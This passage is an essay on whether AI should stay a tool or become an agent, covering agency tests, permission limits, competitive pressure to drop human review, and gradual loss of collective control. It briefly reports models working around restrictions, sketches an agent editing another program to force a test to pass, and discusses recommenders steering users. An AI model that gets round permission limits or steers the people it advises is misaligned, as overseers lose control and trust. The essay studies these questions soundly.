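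Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that a planner that only advises and never modifies itself might be the best option, and that ruling out self-modification would remove one part of the work, but he denied that such a planner was an obvious or easy solution. Karnofsky thought even self-improvement could stay under control if the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a new tool.

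### From text predictor to agent

Neither of them described the kind of AI that developers went on to build. A language model predicts one word after another until the answer is complete, then stops. It has no list of possible actions and no explicit score for outcomes.

Suppose a programmer asks such a model why her software fails a test. The model can suggest a fix, but she has to type it in and run the test again. Developers can turn this adviser into an agent by surrounding it with fairly ordinary software:

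1. **A loop.** A program sends the model a new request after each answer, until the test passes.
2. **Memory.** The program keeps a record of what has happened and includes it in each request, so the model can avoid suggesting the same failed fix twice.
3. **Access to software.** When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the program runs the command and adds the result to the next request.
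4. **Permission to act.** The program stops asking the programmer to confirm each command, and changes her files directly.

The model can be the same at every stage. By the last one, the programmer might read only a summary of what changed.

The writer Dan Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, makes the same point with office macros, which are recorded sequences of commands run with one keystroke. He imagines a macro that emails a friend a request for help with writing macros, then displays the reply. Next he adds a rule to run any code the friend sends. If the code fails, the macro emails back the error message with another request, and if the friend gives up, it tries another friend. Further rules split a big job into steps and send an email about each. Finally, Davies replaces the friends with a chatbot, which makes the macro an AI agent.

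In this story, the macro became dangerous as soon as it ran code that nobody had checked, long before the chatbot arrived, because a practical joker among the friends could have wrecked the computer. Davies thinks AI companies that respond to misbehaving agents by trying to build better-behaved models are like an office worker who promises the IT department to find more sensible friends. He would rather put a person back in the loop to check things. He admits it's "not quite as simple as that", because the world has no IT department and banning agents would give up far more than banning his macro.

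The comparison also understates the model's importance. The same loop around a language model from 2020 would have achieved very little, because the model would soon have got stuck. Developers now train models on long tasks inside such loops, so part of the ability to act over many steps is in the model itself. Davies is right that the loop is simple, but that makes its absence a poor safeguard, because almost any competent programmer can add one to a capable enough model.

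A limit on a model, such as a compute cap or a training method like Bengio's, affects everyone who uses the model, but it doesn't determine whether a particular bank or hospital runs it as a tool. A limit on permissions does determine that, but only for one installation. If a company lets anyone download its model, users can write a new loop with no limits. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can monitor and refuse some uses, though customers can still connect the model's answers to their own software. "Tool" therefore describes an installation better than a model, and a promise to release only tools is hard to keep once the model is good enough to run an agent.

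### A formal test for agency

If one model can be part of both a tool and an agent, a precise test for agency would be useful. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

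Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can reach the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

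*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, and lets the mouse learn about the change, the probabilities for left and right swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. The mouse would also switch if the ice changed so that it usually slipped. These changes of behaviour show that the mouse's move is a decision.

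The method can also identify the mouse's goal. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat alone fails this test for agency because it doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

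They don't discuss route planners, but their test can be applied to them. Suppose so many drivers follow a planner's advice that any road it recommends becomes jammed. A planner that uses fixed average speeds will keep recommending the same road, so it isn't an agent. A planner that learns from past journeys might start spreading drivers across several roads. Together with the process that updates it, this second planner adapts to a change in what its recommendations cause, so it would count as an agent. Yet it still only displays routes, and the drivers decide where to go.

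Kenton and colleagues find something similar in systems that recommend online content. Such a system can get more clicks by pushing people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt and other researchers had earlier proposed preventing this by rewarding the system for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. But if the developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how content affects people's opinions would still change what the system recommends. The system could therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way even though it can only show them content.

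A coding agent trying to make a failing test pass edits a file, but another program overwrites that file whenever the software runs, so the edit has no effect. The agent reads the unchanged error message, finds the other program and edits that instead. Because it has adapted, it counts as an agent. Yet the model inside it is frozen, and Kenton and colleagues think a frozen system generally isn't an agent on its own, because it no longer adapts after training. The coding agent can adapt because the loop includes the result of each action in the next request to the model.

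Even without a loop, a good chatbot would probably suggest a different edit if the programmer told it about the overwriting. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because humans adapt when they learn of such changes, and note that it is easy to tell them in ordinary language. By that standard, a capable chatbot may have some agency before anyone gives it permission to act.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test's result depends on which variables the investigator includes, so two people who draw a system's boundary differently can reach different answers. Their proof that the test correctly identifies agents also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which no existing language model does.

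A regulator couldn't use the test to decide what counts as Tool AI, because the test measures whether a system adapts to get results, while Karnofsky's distinction is about who carries out the action. Under the test, a fixed lending formula can reject thousands of applicants without approval and still not be an agent, whereas a content recommender that only displays a list can be one. But the test does identify a danger that Karnofsky's distinction misses, which is that developers can unintentionally train advisory systems to steer the people they advise.

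### Is "rogue" the right word?

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer and the computer science student Nobel Suhendra reject the common description of an agent that breaks its instructions as having gone rogue. They argue that the idea is contradictory, because a rogue AI would have to be intelligent enough to handle any situation but unable to recognise when following a command literally has become absurd. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether those plans made sense. A truly general intelligence could do that too, they argue, so an AI that doesn't has reached the limits of its generality.

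They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions and earlier text have begun. If that story is about an assistant determined to finish a task despite every obstacle, the model continues it. They think the model can't judge the story itself to be absurd, and they don't expect a body or more tools to change this.

This is a useful warning against assuming that every broken rule reveals a hidden desire. But the contradiction isn't as clear as they suggest. A system could recognise that its user would hate the result and carry on anyway, if its training had rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting the user's wishes, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants and still act against it. And if an agent deletes a company's records, the company has lost them whether the agent was rebelling or continuing a story.

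The description matters more for what people do next. Someone who sees a rebellious model would naturally try to train a more obedient one, while someone who sees a plot extender with too much access would naturally reduce its access, as Davies would. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind warnings of AI catastrophe and also recommends shifting focus from the worst possible consequences to how people embed AI in social and technical systems. Developers can combine better training with tighter permissions. The training makes an agent less likely to try something harmful, and the permissions limit the damage if it does.

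### Permissions as an engineering method

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes several ways to restrict an agent's permissions in public offices and other regulated settings. The simplest is "tool provisioning", which means choosing what software the agent can use. One office might let a model read a database, while another lets the same model change it.

"Tool fencing" leaves the software available but narrows what the agent can do with it. For example, a search tool might cover only one collection of documents, or a form might reject any entry in a field reserved for staff. The tool checks each request, so the limit holds even if the model sends a request outside it. This is much more reliable than instructing the model to leave the field alone.

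"Write staging" puts the agent's changes into a draft, and the official record changes only when someone confirms them. If the bank used it for lending decisions, each refusal letter would wait in a folder until the loan officer sent it. If she had time to read the letter, she could delete a mistaken one before the applicant saw it.

These methods partly answer Yudkowsky, because they don't require anyone to understand the agent's plan. If a payment tool rejects anything above $500, the agent can't use it to make a single $600 payment, however clever its reasoning. But the engineers still have to foresee which actions to restrict. A limit on each payment doesn't stop a hundred small ones, and an agent can do so many things with a web browser or a command line that nobody can list all the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*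 (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

Permission limits also don't prevent bad advice. An agent with no permissions could still write the flu plan, and the ministry could still follow it. Permission limits are best at keeping a system from acting alone, so people need another way to check what it tells them.

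*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* applies these methods to two public services. One helps people find funding for local projects. An AI agent turns each programme's eligibility criteria into executable rules, which run in a sealed environment so that they can't reach other systems. Applicants control how their project is described by checking the system's summary before the search begins. If the system can't determine whether they qualify for a programme, it notifies them and leaves the judgement to them. But nobody approves the individual rules, so the agent largely determines how the system interprets the criteria.

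The other service sorts incoming documents for a public office. An agent reads each document, writes a summary and emails it to the department that should handle it. The designers blocked it from changing anything else in the case records. They saw no need for write staging, because the staff who received the emails could correct mistakes. They also considered having an expert approve every email before the agent sent it.

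As the system became more accurate, its designers chose to leave that approval step out of the final version because errors had become too rare to justify checking every email. An expert now sees a document only when the system's confidence falls below a set threshold, and the agent sends the rest by itself. The limits on the agent are still there, but for most documents the human now observes instead of approving.

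## Would competition push people to give AI more autonomy?

The public office had no competitors. It dropped its approval step because its designers noticed that experts were checking emails that were almost always right. A bank has the same reason to stop checking an AI's loan decisions, and it also has to worry that a competitor might answer applicants in a minute while its own customers wait for a loan officer.

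The best-known argument that competition will push people from Tool AI to AI agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who has since updated it. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools because they act without waiting for people and learn better.

### Acting without waiting

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up nearly all the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed.

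Suppose the bank's AI processes an application and the loan officer then spends 20 minutes checking the result.

| AI's time | Total with her check | Total without it | Gain from removing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.5 times as fast |
| 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 times as fast |
| 24 seconds | 20.4 minutes | 24 seconds | 51 times as fast |

She works equally fast in every row, but the bank gains far more by removing her from the last one. Running many copies of the AI at once wouldn't help, because she could still review only three applications an hour. Gwern concludes that a business might eventually replace its human reviewers with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

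The human reviewer may also start making the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later players let the computer play and picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The humans now mostly prepare opening moves.

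Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game has a clear result and a bad move harms nobody else. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields. But he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain because people want results more than advice, as when someone asks for a route to the airport because they want to get there.

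### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's other argument implies that agents will become better even at answering questions. Suppose a system has to find the credit score above which a bank approves loans, to within a thousandth of the range. It would need roughly a thousand randomly chosen past applications to learn this. But if it can choose which scores to ask about, it can start in the middle, halve the remaining range with each answer, and finish after ten questions.

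A system can also save computation by choosing how long to think about each problem. Some skills barely appear in ready-made data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains few successes to learn from. The robot has to try different movements, see which work best, and try again. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

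Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because the agent can refrain from acting where acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when to refrain. It also compares the two systems only by score, so it doesn't rule out an agent that scores well by doing something its users would hate.

The bigger problem is that Gwern counts very different things as actions. A translation program "acts" in this sense when it selects which words in a sentence to focus on, though it only produces text. AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer, and the finished program could have advised a human player instead of choosing the moves. Developers can therefore use many of these methods and still build a tool. They face a conflict only when a system has to learn by acting in the world, for example by dealing with actual customers.

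A decade later, Gwern's prediction about the market looks good. On the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, the page *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

The prediction about learning was only partly right. Language models got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is much closer to how Gwern expected a tool to learn. But these models were good at imitating agents, and Gwern later wrote that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had made the danger of agents emerging inside tools seem less theoretical. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it achieves, to train models to reason for longer and carry out long tasks.

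### When does checking pay?

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each 20-minute check costs $20. For a business that considers only its own money, the check is worth making when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 1% of tasks, and the reviewer catches half of these errors. She will need 200 checks, on average, to catch one. Those checks cost $4,000, so they are worthwhile only if an error would cost the business more than that. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she will need 2,000 checks, and review is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $40,000. If she also becomes less attentive because errors are so rare, and catches only one in ten, that threshold rises to $200,000.

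So review becomes less worthwhile as AI becomes more reliable, even if the reviewer is as good as ever. That reasoning works for a misdirected email, which the recipient can forward to the right person. But the formula leaves out several things that matter in other cases.

One is harm to other people. Suppose a wrongly refused loan costs the bank $1,000 in lost profit and costs the applicant $10,000. If the error rate is 1% and a check catches half the errors, each check is worth $55 to the two of them together but only $5 to the bank, so the bank won't pay $20 for it. A law that made the bank compensate the applicant would change its decision. Aguirre's liability rules rely on the same principle, though he designed them for much more powerful systems.

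The formula also treats each error as separate, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a software update makes the bank's AI misread the income of every self-employed applicant, and 1,000 of them apply. Checking a random 20 of those applications would cost $400. If the reviewer had a 50% chance of noticing the problem each time, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be about one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because someone who misses an error once will probably miss it again. Still, a few random checks can be well worth the money even when checking everything is not.

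Rare disasters are harder to handle. If one task in a million causes a $1 billion loss, a check that would catch half of these disasters is worth $500 per task. But a company that does 10,000 tasks a year has only about a 1% chance of such a disaster in any given year, so it will probably see a long series of checks that seem pointless. It may also be too small to pay for the damage. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a high-speed trading firm can't put many people in the loop and stay profitable, and when the software fails, people struggle to find the fault before the losses grow.

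Finally, in the formula, the loan officer's value comes only from the errors she catches. Some applicants might want a person to consider their case even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. The bank has no financial reason to offer human review unless these applicants will pay extra for it or would otherwise go to another lender.

### What are developers connecting to AI?

If people are giving AI more freedom to act, the software they connect to it should reflect this. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 "tools", which are functions an agent can call, such as a web search or a bank transfer. Developers published these tools between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software.

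Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

Action tools grew from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, though they made up only 36% of published tools. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are harder to restrict than narrow ones. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the number of software packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

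These figures fit Gwern's prediction, but they count installations rather than actions. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the packages, and treated each installation as one use of every tool in the package. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of package downloads, so the figures may mostly show what programmers were trying out.

An agent with action tools may still need a person's approval for each action. Claude Code, for example, can ask before it acts, but has a setting that skips the requests. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how far the agents could go alone, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The study is therefore good evidence that people want AI that can act, but much weaker evidence that they have stopped supervising it.

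### What would people give up?

Mathematics in 2026 is a hard test of Aguirre's prediction that people would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without autonomous general AI. Mathematicians can "formalise" a proof by rewriting it in a language in which a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

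In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, the roughly 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups. According to its announcement, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff completed it in 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

People directed the agents in both projects, but checking every step themselves would have taken much more work. At 20 minutes a page, one person would have needed 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to check all 15,000 pages. A tool limit that required this would have slowed mathematicians down a great deal.

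Aguirre's rules might have permitted some of this work. A system that could only write proofs would be narrow and so fall in a lower tier, and he is counting on AI to help write the proofs that will make other software safe. But Anthropic's Claude models are general, so a team of agents built on them would probably need the safety guarantee that he expects most companies will be unable to provide. Nobody has shown that a narrow system could have done the work as quickly.

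Mathematics is also close to ideal for agents. A computer can easily check each step, and a failed attempt hurts nobody, so the case for human review is weak. In medicine, by contrast, clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If laboratory research on a drug takes five years and the trials take ten, an AI that finished the research instantly would shorten the process by only a third. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, and it applies to agents as well as to their supervisors.

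On the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre admits that cures for disease would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He argues that moving too slowly is a less serious mistake than moving too fast, because people may not get a second chance if they rush and lose control. If they wait, they can still build AGI once they know how to make it safe, and almost everyone will enjoy the benefits.

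The phrase "almost everyone" leaves out people who will die of those diseases in the meantime. Aguirre's argument also depends on people using the extra time to make AGI safe, and on their rivals waiting too. A company that waits alone loses customers without removing the danger, which is why he wants governments to impose the limit on everyone. The argument is much more persuasive for systems that could cause an irreversible catastrophe than for a team of agents writing proofs, unless those agents could easily be used for something more dangerous.

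### Is full automation the only direction?

Gwern assumes that agents will win because they are better, but Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that automation can win even when it is worse.

Two of their three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft maintenance show the difference. One gives step-by-step instructions to an untrained worker, until robots can replace the worker too. The other analyses data and photographs from a trained mechanic, suggests which tests to run, and creates practice cases to improve the mechanic's skills. Both help repair the aircraft, but the first makes the mechanic's expertise worthless, while the second makes it more valuable.

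Building AI to help experts also has a technical advantage, because such a system can be useful despite its mistakes, while one that works alone has to be right nearly all the time.

Acemoglu and his colleagues give several reasons why businesses might choose the first approach anyway. One is that skilled workers who are hard to replace can demand a larger share of the profits. Suppose a factory earns $10 million a year, with $4 million going to its workers and $6 million to its owners. A machine that cut the total to $9 million and the workers' share to $2 million would leave the owners with $7 million, so they might buy it even though the factory earned less. The economists also blame AI companies' existing business models and the field's fixation on AGI.

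They acknowledge that their evidence on how businesses use AI is largely anecdotal, and that a helpful system can become a controlling one. One of their examples is an assistant that guides custodial workers, many of them with disabilities, through their tasks. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the Amazon app that monitors and fires delivery drivers, and they can't say which use of the technology employers will eventually find more profitable.

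In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose designing agents for collaboration from the start. They point out that if coding agents produced only finished programs, with no source code to read or edit, programmers could use or reject the result but not work on it with the AI. They think people in many other professions are in this position today. They want "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that people can step in before the work is finished. They also want agents to respond quickly, because working with an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question amounts to delegation.

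Such designs could make human review cheaper. Suppose a white-box agent cut the time for a check from 20 minutes to five. If the AI made errors in 1% of tasks and the reviewer caught half of them, checking would be worth its cost when an error would lose more than $1,000, down from $4,000. Review would become cheaper only if the information the agent reveals is accurate, and the pressure to drop the reviewer would return as the AI improved further.

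Building these agents would also require detailed records of how lawyers, doctors and other experts do their work. Unger and Narayanan point out that companies are already collecting such records to automate those jobs.

Governments could encourage collaboration instead. Acemoglu and colleagues list nine kinds of policy, including tax changes, stronger competition between companies, and support for AI that helps staff in schools and hospitals. *Steering technological progress*, which models such policies mathematically, finds that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering it towards workers' interests becomes more desirable at first. Past a certain point, however, steering works less well, and the paper concludes that governments should put more effort into redistributing income. Redistribution could keep people out of poverty, but it wouldn't give the loan officer or the mechanic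 any decisions to make, and it might leave them with little power over whoever owns the machines.

### Slow adoption and the work of control

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect people to have more time than Gwern's argument suggests. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive. Factory owners gained little from just replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

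Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also spread over decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They and their colleagues compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Use was light even in everyday work. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

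They share Aguirre's aim of keeping AI a tool under human control, but they don't think this requires drastic policies. They expect controlling AI to become a larger part of people's jobs. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest was deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to answer for it. If he's right, even instant coding would make an engineer only 1.5 times as productive, and most of the work that involves judgement would remain.

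Narayanan also reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of leading agents had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent succeeds consistently at the same task and whether people can recover from its failures. He concluded that, for the time being, an agent could be general-purpose, automated or suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three. He was judging the agents of mid-2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

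AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it (giving it goals that match what people want). The McKinsey survey did find that adoption has sped up at large companies. Replying to a related objection in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, because organisations and laws still have to change. Their comparison with electricity would be much less reassuring if AI agents became able to reorganise a business themselves, since electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them.

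Slow adoption would help only if people used the time to make rules. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with measures such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. These don't require anyone to approve individual trades, and no firm can gain an advantage by switching them off. A law requiring a person to read every loan refusal would be far more expensive, but it would also stop lenders from gaining an advantage by skipping the review, because the 20 minutes it takes a loan officer would be required of their competitors too.

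## Could people lose collective control even if every AI obeys?

Voters would have to get a government to pass any law requiring lenders to keep their human reviewers. Some researchers think people could lose that kind of power over government even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

People can control each AI separately without controlling what the AIs do together, just as each driver in a traffic jam controls a car but can't clear the road. Suppose every bank has an AI that lends as its directors instruct, every newspaper has one that writes what its editor asks for, and every ministry has one that carries out its minister's policy. All of these people can switch their systems off. The public could still have less and less say over who gets credit, what people read and how officials treat them, because nobody chose the combined result and no single director, editor or minister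 can undo it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling or even seeking power. Companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing AI wherever it did a job better or more cheaply than a person.

### Six premises

Their argument has six steps:

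1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They deliberately vote, strike and boycott, and they also do the work and thinking that the systems can't function without.
3. If AI does the work and thinking instead, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
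5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can pull the others along.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, perhaps not even enough to survive.

The second premise is the least familiar. A government that needs engineers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has a reason to keep their families reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence that comes from being needed, because it has existed in every society so far.

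Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so people kept collective control. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually do both.

Culture has also depended on people. Harmful beliefs have often spread, but those that destroyed their believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, pass on and even consume much of a culture, a belief could spread without benefiting any human. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the training data for later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily copy it.

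This process might not leave people poor. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states they live in, even though their art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### Can one system correct another?

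If AI destroys people's wages, voters can demand that the government tax AI companies and share out the money. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes, which would give the state more power over them.

Something similar could happen with culture. A government that regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they read. Citizens could restrain the government through more direct democracy, but that would make it easier for manipulative media to influence policy. And companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

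This part of the argument shows that correction could fail, but not that it usually does. Governments do sometimes break up monopolies, and newspapers sometimes bring down corrupt ministers. The links between the systems can spread good influence as well as bad, so the outcome depends largely on how much power ordinary people still have when the trouble starts.

### From wages to taxes to bargaining power

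Suppose a country has a national income of $1 trillion. It taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 20%. As AI replaces workers, more of the income goes to the AI's owners.

| Workers' share of income | Tax from wages | Tax from capital | Total tax | Part that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $180 billion | $80 billion | $260 billion | 69% |
| 40% | $120 billion | $120 billion | $240 billion | 50% |
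| 20% | $60 billion | $160 billion | $220 billion | 27% |

The government loses only 15% of its revenue between the first row and the last, but the share that comes from workers falls from most of it to about a quarter. If AI also doubled the national income, the government would collect $440 billion, far more than it started with. It would have less reason to spend that money on schools, because most of its revenue would no longer come from educated workers.

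Workers would lose bargaining power at the same time. A strike by loan officers stops a bank's lending while the bank needs them, but if its AI can handle the applications alone, the directors may hardly notice. The officers can still vote for a party that promises to protect their jobs, but they can no longer put pressure on anyone between elections by striking.

Wages might not give much warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before AI can do everything. While wages were rising, workers would have good reason to doubt warnings of a collapse.

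### What labour's share of income shows

American workers' share of income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share.

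Most of this fall happened too early for current AI to have caused it. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but we can't tell from these figures, because anything that raises profits faster than pay also lowers labor's share.

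Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of income falls. The share fell from 53.7% to 52.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If total income grew by more than 1.7% over that period, workers as a group still received more money. The figures also don't show who owns the capital, or whether politicians have become less responsive to workers.

Using a broader measure, Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. They would like statisticians to record AI's share of income separately from labour's and capital's, and to track how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and how many major corporate decisions they make. Those numbers would be much better evidence for or against their argument.

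### The intelligence curse

The last part of the chain, from tax revenue to political power, has something like a precedent in countries that depend on oil. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises two decades of research arguing that oil-rich states are more likely to have autocratic governments, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. One explanation is that rulers with oil revenue don't need productive citizens.

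Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in people, because that investment will no longer pay. They think the effect could be stronger than with oil, which eventually runs out and needs people to pump and transport it. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

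But the oil states didn't all turn out alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and in each country one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise largely because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide public services to placate their people.

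Norway did better still. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. So oil revenue gives rulers an incentive to neglect their people, but institutions and the threat of revolt can outweigh it. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, so they put more hope in democracy.

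AI also differs from oil in that a rival can always train a better model, so income from AI is less secure than income from an oilfield. This may hurt a particular AI company, but it doesn't help workers, because competition would make their replacements even cheaper. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* also objected that AI that could do every job could design weapons too, so it's odd to imagine a stable society in which a few owners simply collect the profits.

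### When obedience is the danger

Obedient AI could concentrate power because it removes the need to persuade other people to help. Today, a rich person who wants to build a chemical weapon has to find chemists willing to work on it. A company has to attract talented employees, who often have their own ideas about what is worth doing. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them will refuse.

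Tool AI could make the loss of collective control worse. Developers who worry about losing control of AI want it to do what people tell it, but the president's soldiers protect the public because they might disobey. Requiring a human decision doesn't solve this on its own. If one loyal officer can command 10,000 armed drones, a person is still in charge, but the drones have replaced thousands of people who might have refused. To protect collective control, a limit on AI would also have to specify how many people take part in a decision and whom they answer to.

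### What tool limits would change

Limits that keep people in charge of decisions would help with the second premise, because businesses and governments would still need those people. Like Acemoglu and his colleagues, Drago and Laine favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them. They admit that this might keep human work valuable only for a while longer, but think people could use the extra years to acquire skills, savings and political protection.

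AI tools under human control would still put people out of work. On the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre concedes that even if governments prevented AGI, "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years". If an AI tool lets one loan officer do the work of five, the bank can dismiss the other four unless it finds many more borrowers. This can happen even if the remaining officer makes every decision herself.

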